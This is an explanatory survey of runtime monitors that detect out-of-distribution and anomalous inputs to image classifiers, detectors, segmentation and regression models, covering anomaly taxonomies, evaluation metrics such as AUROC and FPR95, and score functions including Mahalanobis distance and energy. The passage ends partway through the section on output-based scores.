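# Anomalous inputs to AI models: how they differ by data type and task, and which monitors catch them

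## Four model tasks, unfamiliar inputs and the measures of a monitor

A machine learning model learns a rule from examples and applies it to inputs that nobody has checked beforehand. Most of these inputs resemble the training examples, but some do not, such as an image of a ladder lying in a car's lane, readings from a drifting temperature sensor, or a photograph of a skin disease missing from the training data. An anomaly is an input encountered during use that the model's training did not prepare it for, or on which its output is unreliable. To catch anomalies, engineers add a runtime monitor, a component that checks the model during use and can reject its predictions. What the monitor must catch depends on the model's task, because each kind of output can be wrong in a different way.

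### Four kinds of output

An image classifier gives the whole image one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used in much of the research, has ten labels, including airplane, bird and truck. A classifier with those ten labels outputs one of them even if the picture shows an apple.

An object detector outputs a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence (a number that should be higher when the box is more likely to be right). The list can have any length, including zero, so a detector can make kinds of errors that a classifier cannot. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) distinguishes missed objects from ghost objects, which are boxes drawn where there is no object. If a detector has no label for ladders, it may draw a box with the wrong label around a ladder in the lane, or draw no box at all.

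A segmentation model outputs a label for every pixel. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a dog crossing the road in front of a car whose model was trained on Cityscapes, a set of street images with pixel labels. Cityscapes has no class for dogs, so every pixel of the dog gets a wrong label, while the pixels of the road and the houses around it may all be labelled correctly.

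A regression model outputs a number, such as a person's age or the remaining life of a bearing. Classification, detection and segmentation all depend on a list of labels, and an input's content can fall outside that list. Regression has no such list, but an input can still be unlike the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large comparison of monitoring methods, applied an age estimator for photographs of faces to pictures of textures and scenes. The estimator computes a weighted average of the ages from 0 to 100, so every picture gets an age in that range, and the number alone does not show that there was no face. The paper also mentions a model that rates how positive a film review is and receives a sentence unrelated to films. For regression, it is therefore useful to ask whether the input resembles the training data and how far off the number is likely to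 be.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs

Statisticians treat the training data as a sample from a probability distribution over pairs of an input $x$ and its correct answer $y$. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. For a classifier trained to tell cats from dogs on daylight photographs taken in gardens, another such photograph is in-distribution and an X-ray is OOD.

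The distribution can change in two ways that call for different responses. Under covariate shift, the input's appearance changes but the right answer stays within what the model was taught. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model trained on pictures of a dog on grass and tested on a dog in a raincoat against a dark background, where "dog" is still the correct answer. Under semantic shift, the content changes so that no answer the model can give is right. The paper's example is a fox shown to a classifier for dogs and cats. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) writes this condition as $y \notin \mathcal{Y}_{in}$, meaning that the true label is not in the set of training labels. The formula needs a label set, so it covers the fox and the dog on the road but has no direct counterpart in regression.

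Readers who go to the literature will find the same words with other meanings:

- Tamang and colleagues count any difference between the training and test distributions as OOD, the raincoat included. Zhang and colleagues require nearly all of the new distribution to lie where the training distribution has practically no probability, and they keep a blurry photograph of a dog in-distribution because its label is still on the list.
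- Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, define semantic shift as a change in the relation between input and label while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Read literally, that excludes the fox, since a fox changes the inputs too, yet their own test for semantic shift uses pictures from unseen classes.
- Ferreira and colleagues call an unknown class a "novelty" and use "semantic shift" for a known object in an unusual state, such as an overturned truck.

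The differences in vocabulary reflect a practical disagreement about what a monitor should reject. Zhang and colleagues count it as an error if a monitor flags the blurry dog, because a person would still call it a dog and the classifier may well get it right. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, agree for most applications but make an exception for high-risk ones such as medical images, where a cautious operator may want the model to answer only on inputs just like those it learned from. Ferreira and colleagues would judge a monitor by whether it catches wrong predictions, whatever their cause. A classifier can be right on some OOD inputs and still make mistakes on ordinary ones. At the time of their survey, the best classifier on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes, was right on about 91% of its in-distribution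 test images. A monitor can do well by one of these standards and badly by another, so its score means little unless readers know which inputs the testers wanted it to reject.

OOD inputs also differ in how much they resemble the training classes. Near OOD inputs resemble them closely and far OOD inputs hardly at all. For the cat-and-dog classifier, a fox is near OOD and a photograph of gravel is far OOD. With CIFAR-10 as the training set, Zhang and colleagues use photographs of other everyday objects as near OOD, and handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places as far OOD. They could not divide the ImageNet test sets by meaning, because a thousand varied classes leave too little that is clearly unrelated. They divided them by how well existing monitors performed, so near OOD there partly means "hard for the monitors of 2023". The labels also vary between papers. *Recent Advances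 in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) puts iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, in the near group for ImageNet, whereas Zhang and colleagues put it in the far group. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) replaces the two groups with a graded scale, which runs from animal subspecies that are almost in-distribution to clearly unrelated objects such as a gasket.

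### Where a monitor gets its data

Once a model is in service, its monitor has to work from indirect signs, because it doesn't have the right answers that a benchmark provides for checking each prediction. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (2021) and, later, Ferreira and colleagues sort monitors by where those signs come from.

An input monitor examines the image or signal, often before the model processes it. Classical signal processing works well for detecting sensor defects and problems with lighting and weather, but badly for new kinds of object. Because an input monitor is independent of the model, a separate team can build it, but it has no information about the model's weaknesses. Ferreira and colleagues recommend input monitors when the designers have clearly stated the conditions in which the system should work and the model is reliable in those conditions.

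Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a new set of numbers, called activations. Some monitors compare the activations for a new input with those from the training data, which lets them use what the model has learned. These monitors need memory and computing time, and researchers have not agreed on which layer to use.

Monitoring the output takes the least computation. A classifier outputs a label and a confidence score, and the monitor rejects predictions with low confidence. It misses errors made with high confidence, which are common in neural networks. Most output monitors also require a classifier. Ferreira and colleagues decline to rank the three places to monitor, because published experiments use different tests and their results conflict.

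### From a score to a decision

A monitor usually computes one number for each input, the anomaly score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. It rejects the prediction if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. A lower threshold catches more anomalies but also raises more false alarms. Researchers mostly want to compare scores without fixing a threshold, so they use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold moves. The area under it equals the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input. A perfect score has an AUROC of 100%, and a score no better than chance has an AUROC of 50%.

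In an invented example, a monitor gives three normal inputs scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and two anomalies scores of 0.5 and 0.9. These inputs form six pairs of one anomaly and one normal input. The anomaly has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 83%.

The AUROC does not measure how far apart the normal and anomalous scores are. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, construct monitors that all reach an AUROC of 100%, some with a wide gap between the two sets of scores and some with almost none. An operator would much prefer a wide gap, because a threshold slightly off the ideal would still separate normal inputs from anomalous ones.

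FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate is 95%. Lower is better, and a monitor whose score carries no information gets about 95%, as *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) notes. What FPR95 measures depends on which inputs count as "positive", and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that papers differ on this. If anomalies are positive, the threshold catches 95% of them and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs flagged by mistake. If normal inputs are positive, the threshold accepts 95% of them and FPR95 is the share of anomalies missed.

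The two FPR95 figures can differ widely. Suppose one normal input in ten is odd enough to score above every anomaly, and the other nine score below every anomaly. Catching 95% of the anomalies means flagging 10% of the normal inputs, so FPR95 is 10%. Accepting 95% of the normal inputs requires a threshold above every anomaly, so the monitor accepts all the anomalies and FPR95 is 100%. AUROC is 90% in both cases.

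Papers differ on whether normal or anomalous inputs count as positive, and a reader has to check this before comparing FPR95 values from two papers. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced the widely used scoring method ODIN, counts normal inputs as positive, as does the first version of *OpenOOD* (2022). Version 1.5 (2023) counts anomalies as positive. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark for medical images, counts anomalies as positive for the AUROC but sets the FPR95 threshold so that 95% of the normal data is accepted as normal.

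Accepting 95% of normal inputs is the easier rule for an operator to apply, because it requires only normal data, and a representative sample of future anomalies is seldom available. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested this rule with ODIN on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using photographs of house numbers as the anomalies. The AUROC was 89.9%, but with the threshold set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, ODIN also accepted 50.9% of the house numbers.

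Tests of object detectors usually apply AUROC and FPR95 only to the boxes the detector has drawn, so an unknown object without a box affects neither measure. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) shows pictures in which a detector trained on driving scenes draws no box around any of the unknown objects. A fair test has to measure unknown recall, the share of all unknown objects in the picture that the detector finds and marks as unknown.

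### What happens when anomalies are rare

When anomalies are the positive class, precision is the share of alarms that are real, which matters to the person who has to respond to them. Recall, or the true positive rate (TPR), is the share of anomalies that the monitor catches. Average precision (AP) summarises the precision over all thresholds and is close to what many papers report as AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Both values also depend on which class is treated as positive, and some papers report one value for each choice.

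Unlike the AUROC, the AP depends on how rare anomalies are. In the example with five inputs, both are 83%. Replacing each normal input with ten that have the same score leaves the AUROC at 83%, because the proportion of correctly ordered pairs does not change. But the AP drops to 58%, because ten normal inputs now rank above the second anomaly instead of one.

The effect on alarms is easiest to see in plain counts. Suppose that 1,000 inputs arrive and 10 are anomalous, and that the monitor catches 95% of the anomalies and raises a false alarm on 5% of the normal inputs. It produces on average 9.5 true alarms and, from the other 990 inputs, 49.5 false ones. The precision is 9.5/59, or about 16%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of anomalies among the inputs and FPR the share of normal inputs flagged,

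$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

This doesn't show up in benchmarks because they contain many anomalies. One of the ImageNet tests in *OpenOOD v1.5* has 45,000 normal images and 49,000 anomalous ones, so the same monitor would have a precision of about 95%. When anomalies are rare, the false alarm rate matters most. In the example, cutting it from 5% to 1% raises the precision from 16% to 49%, whereas catching every anomaly raises it only to 17%. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports a case from the detection of AI-generated images. If 1% of the images are synthetic, a single detector has a precision of 57% and a combination of several detectors only 13%, because the combination flags genuine images 9.4 times as often.

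*Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) concludes that a monitor's true and false positive rates carry over from one set of inputs to another, but its precision does not. Precision depends arithmetically on how common anomalies are. The two rates carry over only if the normal inputs and the anomalies remain of the same kind, which may not be true at a new site. In *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability*, Rashidi (2026) built simple monitors for surveillance video from normal footage of one scene and tested them on that scene and on others. The average AUROC fell from 70% on the familiar scene to 50% on the others, which is chance. Even on the familiar scene, a threshold that caught 90% of the anomalous frames gave a median of about 26,400 false alarms an hour, at 36,000 frames an hour. That figure has little to do with the rarity of anomalies. The monitors were weak and wrongly flagged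 nearly three quarters of the frames, which is not obvious from an AUROC of 70%.

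## The classes of anomaly and how each appears in each task

Engineers testing a monitor have to decide which kinds of anomaly to collect, and researchers have published several lists of classes to help them. The lists overlap on clear cases, such as an object the model has no label for, but they are based on different ideas of what makes an input anomalous. Most are also designed for image classifiers and need some adapting for other tasks.

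### Lists of threats to an image classifier

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, distinguish five threats to a classifier in service:

- A novel class is a kind of object that the classifier has no label for.
- An adversarial input is an image with small changes that make the classifier fail with high confidence.
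- A distributional shift is a change in the attributes of known objects, such as their size, contrast or brightness.
- Noise is damage to the image from small sensor failures or interference from the surroundings.
- An "anomaly", in their narrow use of the word, is a sensor failure so severe that the image loses its meaning, such as a black frame.

A noisy input still has a right answer, but an input from a severe failure does not. For example, a better classifier might recognise the truck in a grainy photograph, but any label for a black frame is arbitrary because the frame shows nothing.

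Whether an object belongs to a novel class depends on the model's labels as much as on the object. The 2021 paper gives the example of a new type of dog shown to a model that identifies dogs. If the model has a label for each breed, none of its labels is correct for the new one. If it has a single label for all dogs, that label is correct and only the dog's appearance is new.

In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues revised the list by grouping inputs that similar methods can detect or mitigate. Sensor defects, fog and darkness now count as covariate shift. Known objects with unfamiliar attributes, such as people in winter clothes when the training images come from summer, form a separate class. Denoising the image or switching to a backup camera can help with a sensor defect but not with unfamiliar clothes. They also added ordinary mistakes on in-distribution inputs, which were not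 in the 2021 list.

The BROAD benchmark, from *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023), also has five classes of anomaly. It shares novel classes, adversarial attacks and corruptions (blur, noise, snow and excess brightness) with the earlier list, and adds synthetic images and images with several valid labels.

The synthetic images are 25 pictures of each of ImageNet's thousand classes, made with two kinds of image generator. The classifier may correctly label a generated picture of a truck, but the operator may still need to know that it isn't a photograph.

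An image with several valid labels is a problem for a classifier that can output only one. Guille-Escuret and colleagues describe a system that looks for dangerous objects and receives a picture of a knife and a hat. If it outputs "hat", the picture passes as safe. This can happen even when both objects are in the training data and the picture is sharp. An object detector could avoid the problem by drawing a box around each object. For this type of anomaly, the benchmark has 2,000 photographs in which at least two known classes each take up a substantial part of the picture.

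The extra classes matter for testing because the monitors that Guille-Escuret and colleagues tried did well on novel classes but inconsistently on the rest.

### Operating conditions, training data and model

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) sorts inputs by the boundary they cross instead of by their cause. The outermost boundary is the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work. The term comes from car safety. The European aviation regulator EASA applies it to individual machine learning components and includes limits on environment, geography and time of day.

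Dario and colleagues' own example is a model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. Its ODD requires the aircraft to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10 degrees to either side. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, and the landing must take place in clear daylight without fog or rain. They then define three classes of threat:

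- An ODD violation is an input from outside the stated conditions, such as an image from a night landing.
- An OOD threat is an input from inside the ODD that the training distribution does not cover. An example would be a desert airport on a clear day when all the training runways lie in green country.
- An in-distribution error is an input that resembles the training data and still makes the model fail.

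Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, make similar distinctions, using the example of a traffic sign detector for European cars. A Chinese sign lies outside the ODD. A rare European sign lies inside the ODD, but the model may not learn it from only a few training images. The model may also fail to learn a particular sign because the developers chose training settings that maximised the model's overall score. Hodge and colleagues call both failures OOD with respect to the model, whereas Dario and colleagues would call the one caused by the training settings an in-distribution error.

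In practice, data and systems don't always fit this map. Dario and colleagues place the training distribution inside the ODD because safety authorities recommend collecting training data that represents the ODD. But when they checked their own 12,212 training images, they found that only about 64% fell within the ODD and removed the rest. The ODD also doesn't help with a car meant to drive itself anywhere. As Hodge and colleagues note, such a car's ODD covers the whole world, so no input can violate it.

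Researchers disagree about how to classify adversarial inputs. Dario and colleagues count them among the in-distribution errors, while Yang and colleagues treat them as covariate shift, as do Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Jaziri and colleagues help explain the disagreement by observing that an adversarial image has nearly the same pixels as a normal one but produces drastically different activations inside the network. It therefore looks normal or anomalous depending on whether one measures its pixels or its activations. Adding a few black pixels can have the opposite effect, changing the image obviously but the activations hardly at all.

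### Model scope

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, define a boundary that depends on the model's answers. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for an input $x$, and $\Omega(x)$ the right answer. The model scope is the set of inputs on which the model is right:

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x \in \mathcal{X} \mid f(x) = \Omega(x)\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of all possible inputs. A perfect monitor in this sense accepts every input in $\mathcal{D}_f$ and rejects all others. Nobody can list all of $\mathcal{D}_f$, because that would require the right answer to every possible input, but testers can check whether any labelled example is in it.

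Each model has its own scope, as one set of adversarial images in BROAD shows. Guille-Escuret and colleagues computed small changes to ImageNet photographs to fool a Vision Transformer, a common type of image network, and its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 0.4%. On the same altered images, the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a network with a different design, fell only from 74.2% to 68.0%. Nearly all the images were outside the Vision Transformer's scope, but about two thirds were inside the ResNet-50's.

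OOD inputs and inputs outside the model scope overlap only in part, because a model can be right on some OOD inputs and wrong on some in-distribution ones. If the model gives the right answer on an OOD input, a monitor that rejects the input makes the system less available without making it safer. A monitor that looks only for unfamiliar data also misses errors on in-distribution inputs.

Guérin and colleagues illustrate both mismatches by brightening CIFAR-10 test images. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the original images, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. If a tester defines every image at factor 2 or above as OOD, a perfect OOD monitor would reject all the images at factor 2, including the 80.4% that the classifier gets right. It would also accept all the original images, including the 6.3% that the classifier gets wrong.

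A model cannot generalise to novel classes, so one of the two mismatches, correct predictions on anomalous inputs, does not occur for them. The model can still get in-distribution inputs wrong, so even a perfect detector of novel classes lets some wrong predictions through.

### Four definitions of an anomaly

The published classes of anomaly rest on four definitions. An anomaly can be an input that departs from a specification, from the training data, from the list of labels, or from the inputs the model gets right. Each definition has a good argument for it and a case where it works badly.

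Defining anomalies by specification suits engineers who have to justify a monitor to a regulator. They can write down the operating conditions before they train the model and check them with fixed rules. Dario and colleagues note that this makes it possible to verify and certify the monitor. The definition also works for numerical outputs. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, give the example of a model that approximates a straight line, $y = at + b$. The requirements set a band around the line, and any output outside the band is an anomaly.

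But engineers often turn to machine learning because they can't write a full specification. For example, nobody can list every way a pedestrian might look. Part of the specification may instead come from testing the model. Kaakai and Raffi worked with the carmaker Renault on a model that inspects welds, and set limits on the brightness and blur of its images. They found these limits by altering images and observing where the model's performance dropped.

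Defining anomalies by the training data reflects the limits of test results. If a model is right on 95% of its test images, that figure applies to images from the same source, and there is no comparable evidence for other images, even if the model happens to do well on them. The definition also doesn't depend on the model, so testers can keep the same set of anomalies when they retrain it. Guille-Escuret and colleagues mention cases where an operator wants an alarm even though the output is right, such as synthetic images and failed adversarial attacks. An alarm for a failed attack lets the operator know that someone is trying to attack the model.

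The weakness is that nobody can say exactly where the training distribution ends. The brightened images, for example, have no natural point at which they leave it. Guérin and colleagues add that even ordinary test images lie outside the region that the training images span, so only the training images clearly belong to the distribution.

The label set gives a much clearer boundary between in-distribution and anomalous inputs. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes a combined monitor for image classifiers, treats an input as in-distribution unless its class is new. This definition fits the remedies available to developers. More varied training images may help with covariate shift, such as poor lighting, but under semantic shift a classifier cannot give the right answer for a class missing from its labels, however many images it is trained on.

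This distinction also becomes unclear when the image is degraded enough. Guérin and colleagues ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog should keep its label. The picture of the knife and the hat is a harder case, because both labels are on the list but neither is a sufficient answer. The definition is also not useful for regression.

Model error is the class of anomaly closest to what a safety engineer wants to prevent. Guérin and colleagues argue that OOD detection is a stand-in for catching wrong predictions, and that testers with labelled data can directly measure how well a monitor catches them. Defining anomalies as model errors works for all four tasks and doesn't require deciding how bright an image must be to count as OOD.

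A model's scope depends on the rule for what counts as wrong. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues divide the overlap of the predicted and true boxes by the total area the two boxes cover. They accept a box if this ratio is at least 0.7, whereas most applications use 0.5, and they count the whole image as wrong for one missed or ghost runway. Changing either rule changes which images a monitor should reject. In regression, someone has to choose a tolerance, such as two metres or ten per cent. Lucky guesses also count as right. If a model that tells cats from dogs guesses on images too foggy to read, it will be right on about half of them, and those images fall within its scope.

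Kaakai and Raffi raise a more basic doubt about judging inputs one at a time. A well-designed industrial system has no single point of failure, so one wrong prediction should not cause an accident. They worry more about a model that keeps failing for some time, because other faults may occur during that period. They therefore think a monitor should consider the recent past and the near future as well as the current prediction.

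Model error seems the best of the four definitions for deciding whether a monitor makes a system safer, because accepting wrong answers is the danger and rejecting right ones makes the system less useful. The classes are still useful for choosing the test inputs. In their 2024 survey, Ferreira and colleagues recommend including every threat judged likely in the safety analysis. An operator who wants to know about synthetic images or failed attacks needs a separate test for them.

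### The lack of an agreed taxonomy

In 2023 Kaakai and Raffi wrote that, to the best of their knowledge, no taxonomy of anomalies specific to AI was an undisputed reference. Later surveys have not settled the matter. Ferreira and colleagues found no common naming convention in 2024, and the works published since then still use "semantic shift" in several ways:

- Hodge and colleagues include new classes, along with changes in what an existing label means.
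- Jaziri and colleagues use the term only for new classes.
- Dario and colleagues use it for new classes and for unusual states of known ones, although three of them also worked on the 2024 survey, which leaves new classes out.

The names of the detection tasks vary too. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) uses "OOD detection" for semantic shift and "anomaly detection" for covariate shift, while Yang and colleagues say anomaly detection can target either shift. Dario and colleagues would reserve "OOD monitor" for monitors that examine the input data or other data about the conditions. They would call a monitor that uses the model's activations or outputs an "out-of-model-scope monitor", because its alarm may come from the input or from the model's handling of it. Most methods published as OOD detectors would then need a new name.

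Most of these works separate a change in appearance from a change in content, and Hodge and colleagues and Dario and colleagues both distinguish the ODD from the training data and the model. An operator needs to know an anomaly's class to respond to it. Jaziri and colleagues note that some inputs call for denoising, some for discarding and some for retraining the model. The usual single anomaly score doesn't distinguish these cases. In their tests on CIFAR-10, the scores for different kinds of anomaly were well separated from those of normal images but overlapped heavily with one another.

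### Classes of anomaly by task

The table shows how each class appears in the four tasks, and in time series and text. The column headings give the part of the input or output that can be anomalous. In an image classifier that part is always the whole image, but in the other cases it can be much smaller.

| Class of anomaly | Classification (image) | Detection (box) | Segmentation (region) | Regression (value) | Time series (reading or window) | Text (token or document) |
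|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New content | An unknown object gets a known label | An unknown object gets a wrong label or no box | The object's pixels get known labels | An unfamiliar input gets a plausible value | A window contains a new type of machine fault | A document has a topic with no label |
| Known content in an unusual state | An overturned truck gets another label | The truck's box is missing or has the wrong label | Parts of the truck get other labels | The value is off for the unusual object | A familiar machine runs at a new load | A familiar topic appears in a new dialect |
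| Changed conditions | Fog changes the whole image | Boxes around faint objects disappear | Fog blurs the edges of regions | The value is too high or too low | A new season shifts the whole window | The writing style changes throughout a document |
| Sensor fault or damage | The image is noisy or black | Objects behind dirt lose their boxes | Dirt spoils one region | A damaged input gives a wrong value | One reading jumps, or a window drifts | A scanning error garbles a token |
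| Adversarial change | Small pixel changes alter the label | A box disappears or a ghost box appears | A region takes the attacker's label | The value moves as the attacker wants | False readings imitate normal ones | One replaced token alters the label |
| Several valid answers | One label must cover two objects | Two boxes solve the problem | Two regions usually solve it | One value must cover two objects | One window contains two faults | One label must cover two topics |
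| Synthetic content | The label may be right for a fake image | The boxes may be right | The regions may be right | The value may fit a face that does not exist | The readings come from a simulator | A program wrote the document |
| Familiar input, wrong output | The label is wrong | The box is misplaced, missing or a ghost | A familiar region gets a wrong label | The error exceeds the tolerance | The forecast or label is wrong | The label or answer is wrong |

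Some classes of anomaly become less common or disappear when a task's output can express more. Images with two objects are a problem for a classifier that assigns one label per image, but an object detector handles them routinely. Classes can also become harder to detect. In a time series, a reading may be anomalous only in context, such as a temperature of 25 °C in January.

Hodge and colleagues mention a fault in which one piece of software assumes Celsius while the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. When the temperature is −5 °C, the correct Fahrenheit reading is 23, which the faulty software treats as 23 °C, a warm temperature. Each reading looks normal on its own, and only a comparison with other information, such as the date, shows that the whole window of readings is wrong.

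### One road scene in four tasks

Suppose a deer is standing 20 metres ahead of a car at dusk, and a drop of water on the camera lens blurs part of the image. Four models receive this image, all trained on daytime street scenes with no animals, taken through a clean lens.

The scene contains several anomalies. The deer is new content, the dusk is a change in conditions, and the water is a sensor fault. If the ODD requires daylight, the dusk alone violates it, and a monitor could reject the image without any information about the deer. A definition based on the label set would count only the deer as an anomaly. Under a definition based on model error, whether the image is an anomaly depends on each model's output.

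The classifier outputs one of three labels: "clear road", "vehicle ahead" or "pedestrian ahead". None is right for the deer, but the model may still give one of them with high confidence. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) explains how this can happen with a model that tells cars from trucks. The model learns only the features that separate those two classes, so if a dog shares some features with trucks, the model may confidently label it a truck. Similarly, the deer's thin legs might lead to the label "pedestrian ahead". The car would still brake in response to that wrong label, but it would not brake if the label were "clear road".

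The detector may draw a box around the deer and label it a pedestrian, or draw no box. Most detectors in service discard boxes whose confidence is below a threshold, which Dario and colleagues set at 0.695 for their runway detector. Suppose the deer would get a "pedestrian" box with a confidence of 0.75 in daylight, and the dusk and the water lower it to 0.60. At a threshold of 0.695, the detector would discard the box, and a monitor that scores boxes would have none to score. A standard test might not record an error, because it compares the boxes with a list of known objects that doesn't include the deer.

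The segmentation model labels the deer's pixels "road". In an image of two million pixels, a deer 150 pixels wide and 100 high takes up less than 1%, so the model could label over 99% of the pixels correctly and still show an empty lane. The drop of water may cover a much larger region of the image, such as part of the pavement, where wrong labels do little harm. A monitor that averages its scores over the whole image could then react more strongly to the drop than to the deer.

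The regression model estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle. It may return 45 metres, the distance to a parked car behind the deer. That value is ordinary for a street, and it comes with no strange label or missing box. At 50 km/h, the vehicle would reach the parked car in 3.2 seconds but the deer in 1.4. The model might also respond to any large shape in the lane and return the correct distance, 20 metres. The image would then be within this model's scope but outside the classifier's.

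## How monitors score an input, and the limits theory sets

A runtime monitor has to turn an input such as the deer at dusk into a single number or a yes-or-no answer. Researchers have proposed many ways to do this, and *Monitizer* (Azeem, Grobelna and colleagues, 2024), a software tool for tuning and comparing monitors, includes a library of 19. Most of them score the input, the activations or the output, and some measure how much several models disagree. In the formulas below, a higher score means a more anomalous input, although many papers use the opposite sign.

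### Scores from the input

The simplest input monitors check a few measurable properties. Dario and colleagues built one for their runway images in four steps:

1. Compute the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (how varied the pixel values are) and amount of edges of every training image.
2. Fit a probability curve to the values of each property.
3. Set limits on each curve that cut off the most extreme values, for example the most extreme 1%.
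4. In service, compute the same four properties and reject the image if any of them lies outside its limits.

If each check rejects 1% of normal images, the four together reject between 1% and 4%, depending on how often they reject the same image. This kind of monitor can catch thick fog, which removes edges. It will probably miss a deer on an ordinary road, because the deer hardly changes the four values. It also checks each property separately, so it accepts an image with ordinary brightness and an ordinary amount of edges even if that combination never occurred in training.

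An autoencoder can respond to more complicated patterns. It is a network that compresses an input $x$ into a short code and then rebuilds it from the code as $\hat{x}$. Engineers train it on normal data until the rebuilt inputs closely match the originals. The score is the reconstruction error,

$$S(x) = \sum_i (x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2,$$

where $i$ runs over the pixels or readings. The short code has room only for patterns that are common in the training data, so the autoencoder should rebuild unfamiliar content badly.

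Models sometimes accurately rebuild images unlike those they trained on. Li and colleagues added noise to images and used a diffusion model, an image generator trained on ImageNet, to restore them. It often restored pictures of textures accurately, although it had never trained on them. A monitor based on a diffusion model or an autoencoder fails if the model learns to rebuild images in general.

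### Scores from the activations

Feature monitors use the activations inside the network, usually those of the layer just before the output. Let $z$ be the list of these activations, or features, for an input. The Mahalanobis monitor computes the average feature list $\mu_c$ for each class $c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. It then measures the distance to the nearest class average:

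$$S(x) = \min_c\, (z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c).$$

The matrix makes a deviation count for more in a direction where normal data vary little. Suppose two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 3. An input 3 units from the average along the first feature scores $3^2/1^2 = 9$, while one 3 units away along the second scores only $3^2/3^2 = 1$. The formula fits best when the features of each class form an oval cloud. Its scores can be misleading for a class with two separate clusters, because the average lies in the empty space between them.

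A nearest-neighbour monitor makes no assumption about the shape of the feature distribution. It stores the features of the training data and scores an input by the distance from its features $z$ to the $k$-th closest stored example, $S(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$. With $k=1$, a single odd training image close to an anomaly is enough to make the anomaly look normal, so engineers often choose a larger $k$. The monitor needs memory to store the features and time to search them.

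Box abstraction needs less of both. The monitor clusters the training features and records the minimum and maximum of every feature in each cluster. These ranges define one box per cluster. The monitor then accepts an input if at least one box contains all its features. The result is a yes or no with no adjustable threshold, so Azeem and colleagues could not compute an AUROC for it.

A few odd training examples can stretch a box over a lot of empty space. Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend building the boxes without the training examples that the model gets wrong. One of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and in a two-dimensional plot of the features these images often lay far from the rest of their class. The change takes almost no extra work, and over 54 test settings it slightly raised the average share of wrong predictions caught, from 75%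 to 77%, while the share of alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%.

### Scores from the output

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit. Let $f_k(x)$ be the logit for class $k$ out of $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}.$$

The oldest and simplest output monitor takes the largest of these numbers, the maximum softmax probability, and uses $S(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$ as the score. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed a different score, the energy:

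$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}.$$

$T$ is a setting called the temperature, which is 1 in the example below. Without the minus sign, the expression is the log-sum-exp of the logits.

Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs the logits (8, 2, 1) for one image and (4, −2, −3) for another. The maximum softmax probability of the first image is

$$\frac{e^8}{e^8+e^2+e^1} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-6}+e^{-7}} \approx 0.997.$$

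The softmax score is also 0.997 for the second image, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, and each logit of the second image is 4 lower than that of the first. No threshold on the softmax score can therefore separate the two images. Their log-sum-exp values are 8.00 and 4.00, so their energies are −8.00 and −4.00. If normal images usually have an energy near −8, an energy threshold of −6 rejects the second image.

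A short derivation in *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2023), a master's thesis, shows what softmax loses. At $T=1$,

$$\log \max_k p_k(x) = E(x) + \max_k f_k(x).$$

When all the logits fall by 4, the energy rises by 4 and the largest logit falls by 4, so the two changes cancel.

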